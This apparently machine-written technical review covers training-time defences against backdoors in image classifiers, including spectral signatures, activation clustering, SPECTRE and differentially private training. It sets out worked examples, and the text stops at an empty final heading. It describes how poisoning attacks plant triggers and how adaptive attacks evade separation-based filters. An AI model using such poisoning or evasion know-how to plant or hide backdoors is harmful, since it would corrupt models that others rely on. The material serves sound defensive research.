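# Backdoor defences that act during training: regularisation, representation screening and their computational cost

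## How a backdoor is learned and what a defence during training can change

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in an input, it gives an output chosen by an attacker. Attackers usually plant the rule by altering a small share of the training examples so that the trigger and the chosen output occur together. The model then learns this association along with its intended task. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoored traffic-sign detector that read ordinary signs about as well as an untampered one but classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed-limit signs.

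In-training defences change some part of an ordinary training step. Whoever runs the training uses them either to keep the model from learning the backdoor or to find the tampered examples from signals that training already produces.

### One training step

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as bird, truck or frog. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.65% of the test images correctly.

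The network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them in steps, each on a small random batch of, say, 100 images. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which every image goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function to produce numbers called activations. Researchers usually call the activations of the last hidden layer, often a few hundred numbers, the image's representation. A final layer turns the representation into ten probabilities, one per class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of data poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), accordingly treats a network as two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier on top of it.

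Next, a loss function compares the probabilities with the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. For an image labelled "bird", the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "bird" a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives 1%. The loss of the batch is the average of the losses of its images.

The gradient then states, for every weight, how fast the batch loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The update moves each weight a small distance the other way:

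new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

With batches of 100, one pass through all 50,000 images, called an epoch, takes 500 such steps. A full run on CIFAR-10 often lasts 100 or 200 epochs.

### The same step on poisoned data

Now suppose that an attacker has altered 2,500 of the 50,000 images, a poisoning rate of 5%. None of them shows a bird. The attacker stamps a small patch in the corner of each and changes its label to "bird", the target class. The training set then contains 7,500 images with that label, a third of them false, and a batch of 100 contains five poisoned images on average. The quantity that training minimises splits into two parts:

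total loss = 0.95 × (average loss on clean images) + 0.05 × (average loss on poisoned images)

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) write the objective as a clean task plus a backdoor task, leaving the weights implicit. They observe that standard training tends to learn both tasks.

Suppose a network classifies the clean images correctly but ignores the patch. It might give "bird" a probability of 1% on a patched truck, for a loss of 4.6. Patched images make up 5% of the training set, so they add about 0.23 to the average loss. Late in training, when the clean loss is close to zero, that is nearly all the remaining loss, and gradient descent keeps working to reduce it. The network could memorise 2,500 exceptions one by one, but a single rule, "patch means bird", removes the loss from all of them at once. The rule doesn't increase the loss on clean images, because none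 of them carries the patch. The clean and patched parts of the objective therefore hardly conflict, and nothing in ordinary training favours one over the other.

The poisoned images may influence training more than their 5% share suggests. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that examples the network gets wrong contribute larger gradients to the update, and a patched truck labelled "bird" is such an example early in training.

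The rule leaves traces in both the representations and the losses. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. Turner and colleagues found that, throughout training, their poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images and often much lower. The same images with the trigger removed kept a high loss, because the network relied on the patch and largely ignored the rest of the image.

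How visible a backdoor's traces are depends on the network's initial weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, plotted the representations of BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10 images in two networks. The poisoned images sat in a fairly isolated region in the network that had already trained on a large clean dataset, but were mixed in with the clean images in the network that started from random weights.

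An attacker can succeed with far fewer than 2,500 images. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the patch attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set) were enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tried succeeded almost every time.

### The attacks that later experiments use

The running example uses BadNets, which adds a fixed patch to an image and changes its label. The Blended attack, introduced in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), also changes the label but spreads the trigger over the whole image. Each pixel becomes α × (trigger pattern) + (1 − α) × (original image), where the pattern may be a cartoon of Hello Kitty or random noise. A small α keeps the pattern faint in the training data, and the attacker can use a larger α when activating the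 backdoor.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) slightly bends every poisoned image with one fixed, smooth distortion, rather than adding anything to it. In their test, human inspectors misjudged 28% of the images, against less than 8% for each of four earlier kinds of trigger, and the attack still succeeded 99.55% of the time on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and Tran assumed that the attacker runs the training. Experiments on in-training defences use the distortion only to poison the data, which can make the attack somewhat weaker. Zhu and colleagues measured 92% success on an undefended network.

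Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct, so a person checking the data sees birds labelled "bird". Stamping the patch on real birds does not work well because, as the split loss shows, the network can already classify those images by their birds and gains little from the patch. Turner and colleagues confirmed that even with a quarter of the target class patched, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. They then distorted the images slightly before adding the patch, making them hard for a network to recognise but not for a person. With 75 such images, success passed 50% for half of the classes. A later clean-label attack, *Narcissus* (2022), needs to poison only 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10, and its attacker needs to know only representative examples of the target class.

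A defence's measured performance depends on which of these attacks it was tested against. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, that many classical data-cleaning tools work against a reusable patch but work poorly when the trigger varies from image to image.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Experiments measure clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly, and attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. When calculating attack success rate, Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class. In the running example, this means setting aside the 1,000 birds in the test set, putting the patch on the other 9,000 images and counting how many the network classifies as birds. If the birds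 were included, a network with no backdoor would score about 10% by classifying them correctly.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate can each mislead when reported alone. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poison, an undefended network had a clean accuracy of 90.46%, close to the 91.19% of the same design trained on clean data, yet the attack succeeded 99.93% of the time. Conversely, a network that assigns every image to one class other than the attacker's target has an attack success rate of zero but is useless as a classifier.

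Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. A defence may stop the network from classifying a patched truck as a bird but leave it classifying the truck as a frog. They also report a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate, which adds one to the fall in attack success, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy and halves the result. This score can hide a large loss of clean accuracy, since a defence that cuts attack success from 99.9% to 2% but lowers clean accuracy by ten percentage points still scores 0.94 out of 1.

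### Who controls what

Most of this research shares a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker and the defender. The attacker can alter only the training data, and only before it reaches the defender. Some versions assume that the attacker knows the network's design. Others assume no such knowledge, including that of Chen and colleagues, who still reached over 90% success on a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned images in a training set of around 600,000. The defender controls the whole training run, which is not the case in every real pipeline, but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger looks like, which class is the target, or whether there is any poison at all.

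A defender who cannot tell whether the training data are clean has to run the defence every time, so its effect on clean data also matters. Zhu and colleagues compared ten established defences with a rival method of their own. Two of the ten reduced clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 from 91% to about 70%.

Researchers differ on whether they assume the defender also has some examples known to be clean. *SCR* (2026), a screening method, assumes a small labelled set of them. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) assumes none, and describes that setting as the most practical and exceptionally difficult. Among the in-training defences that Zhu and colleagues compared, those that needed clean examples used a set 0.2% to 10% the size of the training data, or 100 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. A table of success rates does not show this large difference in what the defender has to supply.

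In the original BadNets scenario, described by Gu and colleagues, a user pays an outside company to train the network, and that company is the attacker. An in-training defence cannot help here because the attacker would be running it.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort defences by when they act. Before training, the defender can clean the data or choose a safer starting point. During training, the defender can change the training procedure, and about a third of the 183 defence papers in their survey do this. After training, the defender inspects or repairs the finished model. Wu and colleagues and *TimeGuard* (2026), a defence for forecasting models, add a fourth stage, in which a filter can catch triggered inputs while the model is in use. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also separates training-time from post-training defenders for language models. The training-time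 defender has the data and the training algorithm, while the post-training defender receives only a trained model.

The boundaries between categories of defence are not sharp. The spectral signatures method trains a network, uses its representations to identify suspect examples, and then trains again without them. Wu and colleagues classify it as a post-training defence, but it needs the training data and the ability to retrain, the same access an in-training defender has.

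### Changing the objective or judging the examples

What a defender can change becomes clearer if the training loss has two extra ingredients:

total loss = average of (weight of example × loss of example) + penalty

In ordinary training every example has weight 1 and the penalty is zero. Screening defences change these weights. They rank the examples by representation, loss or a similar signal, then remove the suspects (weight 0), count them less (a weight between 0 and 1) or unlearn them (a negative weight, so that training raises their loss). Some correct the suspects' labels instead. Regularisation leaves the examples unchanged and restricts what the network can learn from them, through a penalty or a direct change to the gradient or update. Cinà and colleagues make a similar distinction between sanitising the training data and making the training robust.

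Screening that only removes suspect images has to catch nearly all the poisoned ones. If a filter finds 90% of the 2,500 poisoned images in the running example, the 250 that remain make up about 0.5% of the data and are more than three times the 75 that were enough for Turner and colleagues. To leave fewer than 75, the filter would have to catch more than 97%, and any clean images it discards by mistake reduce the training data.

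Regularisation doesn't require identifying suspicious training examples, but it also affects what the model learns from clean images. A restriction strong enough to block a rule supported by 5% of the data may also block genuine patterns that are just as rare, which would reduce clean accuracy.

Wu and colleagues note that training-stage methods generally look for poisoned examples while learning the weights, or alternate between the two. HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, deliberately trains a network to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. It starts from a rough half-and-half split of the data into suspected and trusted examples, trains the network to learn the suspected half and unlearn the trusted half, and uses the resulting losses to improve the split. After several rounds, it recovers clean images from the suspected half, then trains the final model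 on the examples judged clean.

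## Screening learned representations and retraining: spectral signatures

The patch in the running example leaves a trace in the network's representations, and one of the earliest backdoor defences used such traces to find poisoned images. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) train a network, discard the images whose representations are most unusual for their class, and retrain on the rest. They call the trace a spectral signature because it appears in the spectrum, or singular values, of the representations. Several later defences follow the same steps but use different measures of how unusual a representation is.

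### The procedure step by step

The defender first trains the network normally on all the data, including the poisoned examples. The network learns the backdoor, which the defence requires because an unlearned backdoor would leave no trace to detect.

The defender then passes every training image x through the trained network and records its representation R(x). The next steps treat each class separately and go by the labels in the training set, so the patched trucks labelled "bird" count as birds. For each class, the defender:

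1. computes the mean representation m and subtracts it from every R(x);
2. finds the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which these centred representations vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix that has them as its rows);
3. gives each image an outlier score;
4. removes the images with the highest scores.

The score is the squared distance from the class mean, measured only along v:

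score(x) = ((R(x) − m) · v)²

The defender must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, which determines how many images to remove. If the bound is 500, the defender removes the 750 highest-scoring images from each class. The extra half leaves room for clean images that also score highly. The defender then trains a new network from random weights on the remaining images.

This rule applies to every class because the defender doesn't know which one is the target. On CIFAR-10, removing 750 images from each of ten classes discards 15% of the training set. If the bound is too low, too many patched images stay in the training set. The running example has 2,500, so removing 750 "birds" would leave at least 1,750 patched images, many more than an attacker needs.

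### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that each representation is a single number and that a class contains 100 points. Of the 95 clean points, 75 lie at 0, ten at −1.5 and ten at 1.5. The five poisoned points lie at 8. The mean is (5 × 8) / 100 = 0.4. There is only one direction, so each point's score is its squared distance from 0.4.

The poisoned points each score (8 − 0.4)² = 57.76, and no clean point scores more than 3.61. With a bound of five, the rule is to remove 7.5 points. Rounding down to seven removes all five poisoned points and two clean ones.

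If the poisoned points are at 1 instead, the mean falls to 0.05 and each poisoned point scores only 0.90, while the twenty clean points at −1.5 and 1.5 all score above 2. The defence therefore removes seven clean points, and the poisoned share of the class rises from 5% to 5.4%.

| Points | Number | Score with poison at 8 | Score with poison at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, at −1.5 | 10 | 3.61 | 2.40 |
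| Clean, at 0 | 75 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Clean, at 1.5 | 10 | 1.21 | 2.10 |
| Poisoned | 5 | 57.76 | 0.90 |

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and let σ² be a variance that neither group exceeds in any direction. The condition is:

(distance between the clean mean and the poisoned mean)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

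When this condition holds, there is a cut-off along v with less than a fraction ε of the clean points beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points short of it.

The proof uses the fact that the poison adds variance along the line joining the two means, equal to ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between them. If that distance is large enough, v must point roughly along this line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from their own mean, then ensures that the groups overlap very little.

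In the example, σ² is about 0.47 and ε is 0.05, so the right-hand side is about 57. Poison at 8 meets the condition, with a squared distance of 64, but poison at 1 falls far short, with a squared distance of 1. Rarer poison has to lie further away to meet the condition. The means must be about 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24 when 1% is. The method can still work when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof doesn't establish that real networks put poisoned images this far away, which only experiments can show.

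### The original experiments

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class. They tried 18 combinations of trigger, source class and target class, using single pixels and small X and L shapes as triggers. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time.

With 250 poisoned images, the filter removed them all in nine of the 18 cases and left 57 in the worst case. With 500, it never left more than seven. After retraining, attack success was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and clean accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%.

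The same calculation on raw pixels could not find the poisoned images, so the method needs the learned representation. Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies the trigger because it is a strong clue to the label. When they added poisoned car images to the cat class, the top singular value of that class's representations rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

They also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to see whether a more varied class would hide the poison. At most six poisoned images escaped removal. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, remained concerned that the experiments did not test whether harmless outliers could mislead the method. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the method on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where it discarded 15% of the images and lowered clean accuracy from 92.0%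 to 90.9%.

### Clustering instead of projecting

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced activation clustering in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. This method also begins by training on the suspect data and sorting the representations by class. It then compresses each representation to ten numbers and splits each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the method separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It also separated clean from poisoned examples perfectly in a set of traffic signs and in a set of film reviews with a trigger phrase.

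k-means produces two groups whether or not a class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. Size is a rough guide, since clean classes tended to split evenly, but some split 70 to 30. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was usually higher for poisoned classes, though the ranges overlapped. The most reliable test was to train another network without the suspect group and let it classify that group. If the group consists of patched trucks labelled "bird", the new network mostly classifies them as trucks. The defender can then correct the labels and continue training, which took 14 epochs on MNIST, against 80 for retraining from scratch.

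Both methods have trouble when poisoned images are no longer a clear minority of their class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested them on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger. At a poisoning rate of 5%, poisoned images made up a third of the target class, as in the running example. Clustering caught 96% of them, and the spectral score ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 81% of the time. At 10%, poisoned images made up half of the target class, and the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. Clustering caught none of them, and the spectral ranking was right only 54.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

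Tamang's version of clustering flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class, which probably explains why clustering failed. Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but the score formula may be the reason. If half the points in a class lie at 0 and half at 8, the mean is 4 and every point scores 16, so the scores can't separate the two groups.

Clustering also raised false alarms on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. It flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two of five training runs and none in the other three. Tamang found no explanation for the difference.

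### SPECTRE and robust covariance estimation

A small amount of poison can escape detection when clean images vary more in some other direction. Suppose the one-dimensional example has a second axis, along which all the points vary with a variance of 10. The poisoned points are still at 8 on the original axis, but the total variance along that axis is only about 3.5. The direction v therefore follows the second axis, and the scores no longer reflect the gap between clean and poisoned points. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports that this commonly happens with real CIFAR-10 representations.

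Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that the clean points have variance 1 in every direction. In the two-axis example, the variance becomes 1 along the new axis and about 7.4 along the original axis, so v points towards the poison again.

But the defender doesn't know which points are clean. Whitening with the variance of all the points would give both axes a variance of 1 and erase the difference. SPECTRE instead estimates the clean mean and covariance with a robust estimator, which a small share of outliers cannot shift much. In one test with 250 poisoned images, the filter found 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical example in which filtering without robust whitening never reduces the poisoned share.

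Two other changes make this workable. Each representation contained 4,096 numbers, too many for a reliable robust estimate from about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the representations to a smaller, automatically chosen number of dimensions. Its final score also combines several directions instead of relying on one.

Hayase and colleagues compared the three defences on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger. The table gives the attack success rate after retraining.

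| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

Clustering did poorly even though the experimenters specified which of its two groups to remove images from. With 125 poisoned images, both older defences made the attack more successful, because they discarded mostly clean images and so increased the proportion of poisoned ones. The spectral result for 250 poisoned images is much worse than any that Tran and colleagues reported for that number. The two experiments used different triggers and class pairs, and the method may be quite sensitive to these.

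SPECTRE also did better on Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. In a test with 125 poisoned images, it removed all 125, while spectral signatures removed 1 and clustering removed 17.

### Choosing the settings

SPECTRE keeps the original removal rule, so it still needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, consider that requirement impractical. For models that process computer code, they instead removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data. They also varied the model that supplied the representations and the number of singular vectors in the score.

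Other settings worked better than the usual ones in two thirds of the attack scenarios, and no single configuration was best in all of them. For one attack with a varying trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, the usual settings left attack success at 100%, while the best settings reduced it to 4.3%. Finding the right configuration is harder in practice than in an experiment, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure attack success directly.

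Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples removed was only weakly related to attack success after retraining. Qi and colleagues found the same in image experiments. Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the poisoned images in a clean-label attack, yet the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time. Against an attack with a different trigger for each image, removing 63.5% of the poisoned images reduced the success rate to 1.1%.

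### Attacks that weaken the separation

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all rely on what Qi and colleagues call the latent separability assumption, that poisoned and clean examples within the target class form separate groups in representation space. They suggest two reasons why this usually happens. A patched truck still looks like a truck, so the patch must produce a very strong signal to outweigh the rest of the image and make the network predict "bird". The rule "patch means bird" also doesn't depend on wings or feathers, so little in training pushes the network to represent patched trucks and real birds alike. Qi and colleagues found clear separation for all six existing attacks they examined.

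In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), however, the poisoned images barely separated from the rest of the target class. Spectral signatures found none of them for most pairs of classes, even though the experimenters specified which class was poisoned and let the method flag 135 images to find the 100 poisoned ones.

Qi and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks that weaken the separation by altering only the training data. The poisoned data stop the network from relying on the trigger alone, so its representations of poisoned images also reflect their ordinary content. The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that each defence removed from CIFAR-10. The attacker gave 150 images a false label or, in the clean-label case, poisoned 150 correctly labelled images.

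| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blended | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| Adaptive, blended trigger | 13.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive, patch trigger | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After SPECTRE and retraining, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, compared with 76.5% and 97.5% without a defence. In 2018, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade activation clustering, although they called for further work into this.

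Hiding the poison has drawbacks for the attacker. The adaptive blended attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one, which reached 89.0% without a defence, and both adaptive attacks became noticeably easier to detect with about 1,000 poisoned images. Poisoned and clean images also still differed when Qi and colleagues used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best dividing line, so a better detector might exploit this difference.

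*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poisoned examples is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. For instance, methods that isolate examples by their training loss assume that networks learn backdoors unusually quickly.

### In-training defence or data cleaning

Researchers assign spectral signatures to different stages because the method involves two training runs. If "training" means the second run, which produces the final model, the method only cleans the data beforehand. Abbasi and colleagues accordingly discuss spectral and activation filters together with dataset sanitisation, and *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) describes methods of this kind as detecting suspicious samples before training. If "training" means the first run, which produces the model that needs repair, the method looks like a post-training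 defence, and Wu and colleagues classify it as one.

The spectral signatures method is arguably an in-training defence because its user must have the training data and train a network. A data supplier who never trains a network could not use it, and neither could someone who receives a finished model without its training data.

The method can also be one step in a longer defence. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant uses spectral signatures to pick out suspicious examples in its own dataset. For a single defender using the original method, the second training run takes the most computation.

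## Limiting each example's gradient: differentially private training

Spectral signatures work only if the defender can find the poisoned images. A defender can instead keep every image and limit how much each one changes the network's weights. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). It was designed to protect privacy, so that someone who inspects the finished model should not be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Limiting the influence of every record also limits the influence of a single poisoned one.

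### Clipping and noise

An ordinary training step needs only one gradient for the whole batch. DP-SGD computes a gradient for each example, which is the slowest part of the method according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide. It then shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds random noise to the sum and updates the weights. In a simplified version of the notation in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the step is:

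clipped gradient of example i = gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

noisy average = (sum of clipped gradients + z) / B

new weights = old weights − η × noisy average

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i and ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, or norm. The noise z contains one random number per weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC. The defender chooses four settings:

- C, the clipping norm, is the greatest length a gradient can keep. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
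- σ, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise relative to C, and so relative to the most that one example can contribute.
- B is the batch size. A larger batch dilutes the noise, because each step adds it only once.
- η is the learning rate, as in ordinary training.

The privacy budget, ε, depends on σ, the number of steps and the share of the training set in each batch, but not on C or η. A smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. If σ is zero, gradients are still clipped but there is no formal guarantee.

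### A batch with five poisoned images

Suppose a batch contains 95 clean images with gradients of norm 1 and five poisoned images with gradients of norm 10. For simplicity, assume all 100 gradients point the same way, so their norms add up.

| Clipping norm | Clean total | Poisoned total | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| C = 5 | 95 | 25 | 21% |
| C = 1 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
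| C = 0.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |

Clipping each image's gradient at 1 removes the poisoned images' extra influence, but they make up 5% of the batch and so still contribute 5% of the total. Lowering the clipping threshold C doesn't reduce that share, because it shortens every gradient equally. Clipping the batch average, a common way to stabilise ordinary training, would leave the share at its original 34%, because it shortens the clean and poisoned parts by the same factor.

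Noise can hide the poisoned examples' remaining influence, but only if the poisoned group is small. With C and σ both at 1, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 1 per step, which is as much as a single example can contribute. Summed over the 500 steps of an epoch, the noise has a standard deviation of about 22, the square root of 500. An image that appears once per epoch adds at most 1 to the same sum, but the 2,500 poisoned images in the running example could together add as much as 2,500 if their gradients all pointed the same way.

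### What the privacy guarantee implies

The formal guarantee compares two training sets that differ in one example. For any outcome of training, it says that:

probability with one set ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. Let the outcome be that the finished network classifies a particular patched truck as a bird, and suppose this would happen 1% of the time after training on clean data. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, one poisoned example can raise the probability to at most 2.7%.

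For k poisoned examples, the factor becomes e^(kε). Three examples raise the limit to 20%, and five raise it to 148%, which is no limit because it exceeds 100%. Even with ε = 0.1, a very strict budget, the guarantee gives no useful limit for this truck once the attacker has 47 poisoned images. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 for their patch attack on CIFAR-10.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proves that private training resists attackers who can alter only a few examples. Its experiments on two private methods simpler than DP-SGD confirm that attacks succeed once enough of the data is poisoned. Any protection that DP-SGD gives against hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples is therefore supported only by experiments, and it may not carry over to another dataset or attack.

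### Experiments on handwritten digits

The first results were very good. In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) poisoned up to 5% of MNIST's 60,000 training images by inverting four pixels in a corner and changing the label to the next digit, so a patched 3 was labelled 4. With 5% of the images poisoned and no defence, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time. Clipping at C = 1 without noise cut this to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 97.5%. Adding a little noise made almost no difference.

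The privacy guarantee can't explain this result, because clipping alone provides none. Du and colleagues prove that a private model's loss stays higher on outliers than on normal data, but their bound on the difference weakens as e^(cε), where c is the number of outliers. Losses in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative once cε exceeds about 0.4. With 3,000 poisoned images, it is informative only if ε is below 0.00014.

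The clipped network didn't learn the poisoned examples, so their losses stayed high and they were easier to find. Du and colleagues ranked the training images by loss and scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. At a 5% poisoning rate, the score rose from 14.9 with ordinary training to 95.3 with clipping. A defender could therefore use DP-SGD to screen the data before training a final model normally.

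### Gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, used DP-SGD for a different reason. They observed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. They called any defence that reduces these differences "gradient shaping", and used DP-SGD as a ready-made way to do this, whether or not its settings gave meaningful privacy.

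In one experiment, they took a network already trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and continued training it after adding patched images labelled "coat", equal to 1% of the data. The poisoned images' gradients were at first much longer than the clean images', but the difference shrank as the network learned the patch. Clipping therefore removes the most early on, and may only delay the backdoor if shorter but steady gradients are enough to teach it.

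Their tests of the defence used a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker wants one particular test example misclassified and needs no trigger. With a single poisoned example and a simple classifier of shopping records, a clipping norm of 0.1 cut the attack's success from 46.6% to 9.3% and reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. On CIFAR-10, the same norm cut success from 50% to 21% but reduced accuracy by nearly half.

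Several poisoned examples could overcome the clipping. Hong and colleagues explain that each clipped gradient is short, but several in the same batch add up. On the shopping records, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm, although the attacker needed about five examples on average instead of one. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7.1%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

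An attacker can also prepare for the defence. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports that many poisoning attacks are much less effective under clipping, then presents an attack whose gradients are clearly different from clean gradients rather than merely large. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), an attacker who knew the noise level countered the defence fairly well by adding the same noise while preparing the poisoned images. The defence in that experiment clipped only each batch's average gradient, so the result doesn't show how well this method would work against full DP-SGD.

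### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The strongest evidence against DP-SGD as a backdoor defence comes from Huang, Li and colleagues' *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), which uses it as a baseline for their own method of learning features without labels. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, from random weights with 5% of the data poisoned, fixing C at 1 and trying nine noise levels, some of which appear below. The second dataset is a 30-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

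| Training | CIFAR-10, BadNets: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, BadNets: attack success | ImageNet subset, Blended: clean accuracy | ImageNet subset, Blended: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92% | 100% | 82.07% | 95.57% |
| Clipping only | 89.78% | 100% | 55.12% | 84.17% |
| σ = 0.1 | 69.77% | 100% | 50.12% | 89.35% |
| σ = 0.3 | 52.48% | 99.99% | 36.97% | 87.13% |
| σ = 0.5 | 44.24% | 14.56% | 31.60% | 84.23% |
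| σ = 1 | 35.16% | 32.27% | 22.27% | 82.23% |

On CIFAR-10, the network lost almost half its clean accuracy before the patch attack weakened at all. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues report results at σ = 0.5, the setting with the largest gap between clean accuracy and attack success. Some of the remaining 14.56% attack success rate may be ordinary error. A network without a backdoor that was right 44% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly would still assign about 6% of the patched images to the target class.

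On the ImageNet subset, the best setting against Blended used no noise, and the attack still succeeded 84.17% of the time. None of the nine noise levels brought the success rate below 82%.

This way of choosing the noise favours DP-SGD, because a real defender cannot measure attack success without knowing the trigger. Huang and colleagues varied only the noise, but Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found that the clipping norm, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) and the learning rate also changed how well the defence worked. They think this is one reason earlier studies disagreed. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) still describes DP-SGD as highly sensitive to its settings.

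The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results probably differ for other reasons too. MNIST is a much easier task, so clipping does little harm to clean accuracy. In Du and colleagues' attack, the network has to recognise both the patch and the digit to give the attacker's label, which is a more complicated rule than "patch means bird".

The number of poisoned images made a large difference when Huang and colleagues tested Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.05, one version of the attack succeeded 4.3% of the time with 300 poisoned images and 99.4% of the time with 1,250. Clean accuracy was 81% to 82% in both cases.

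### Rare clean examples

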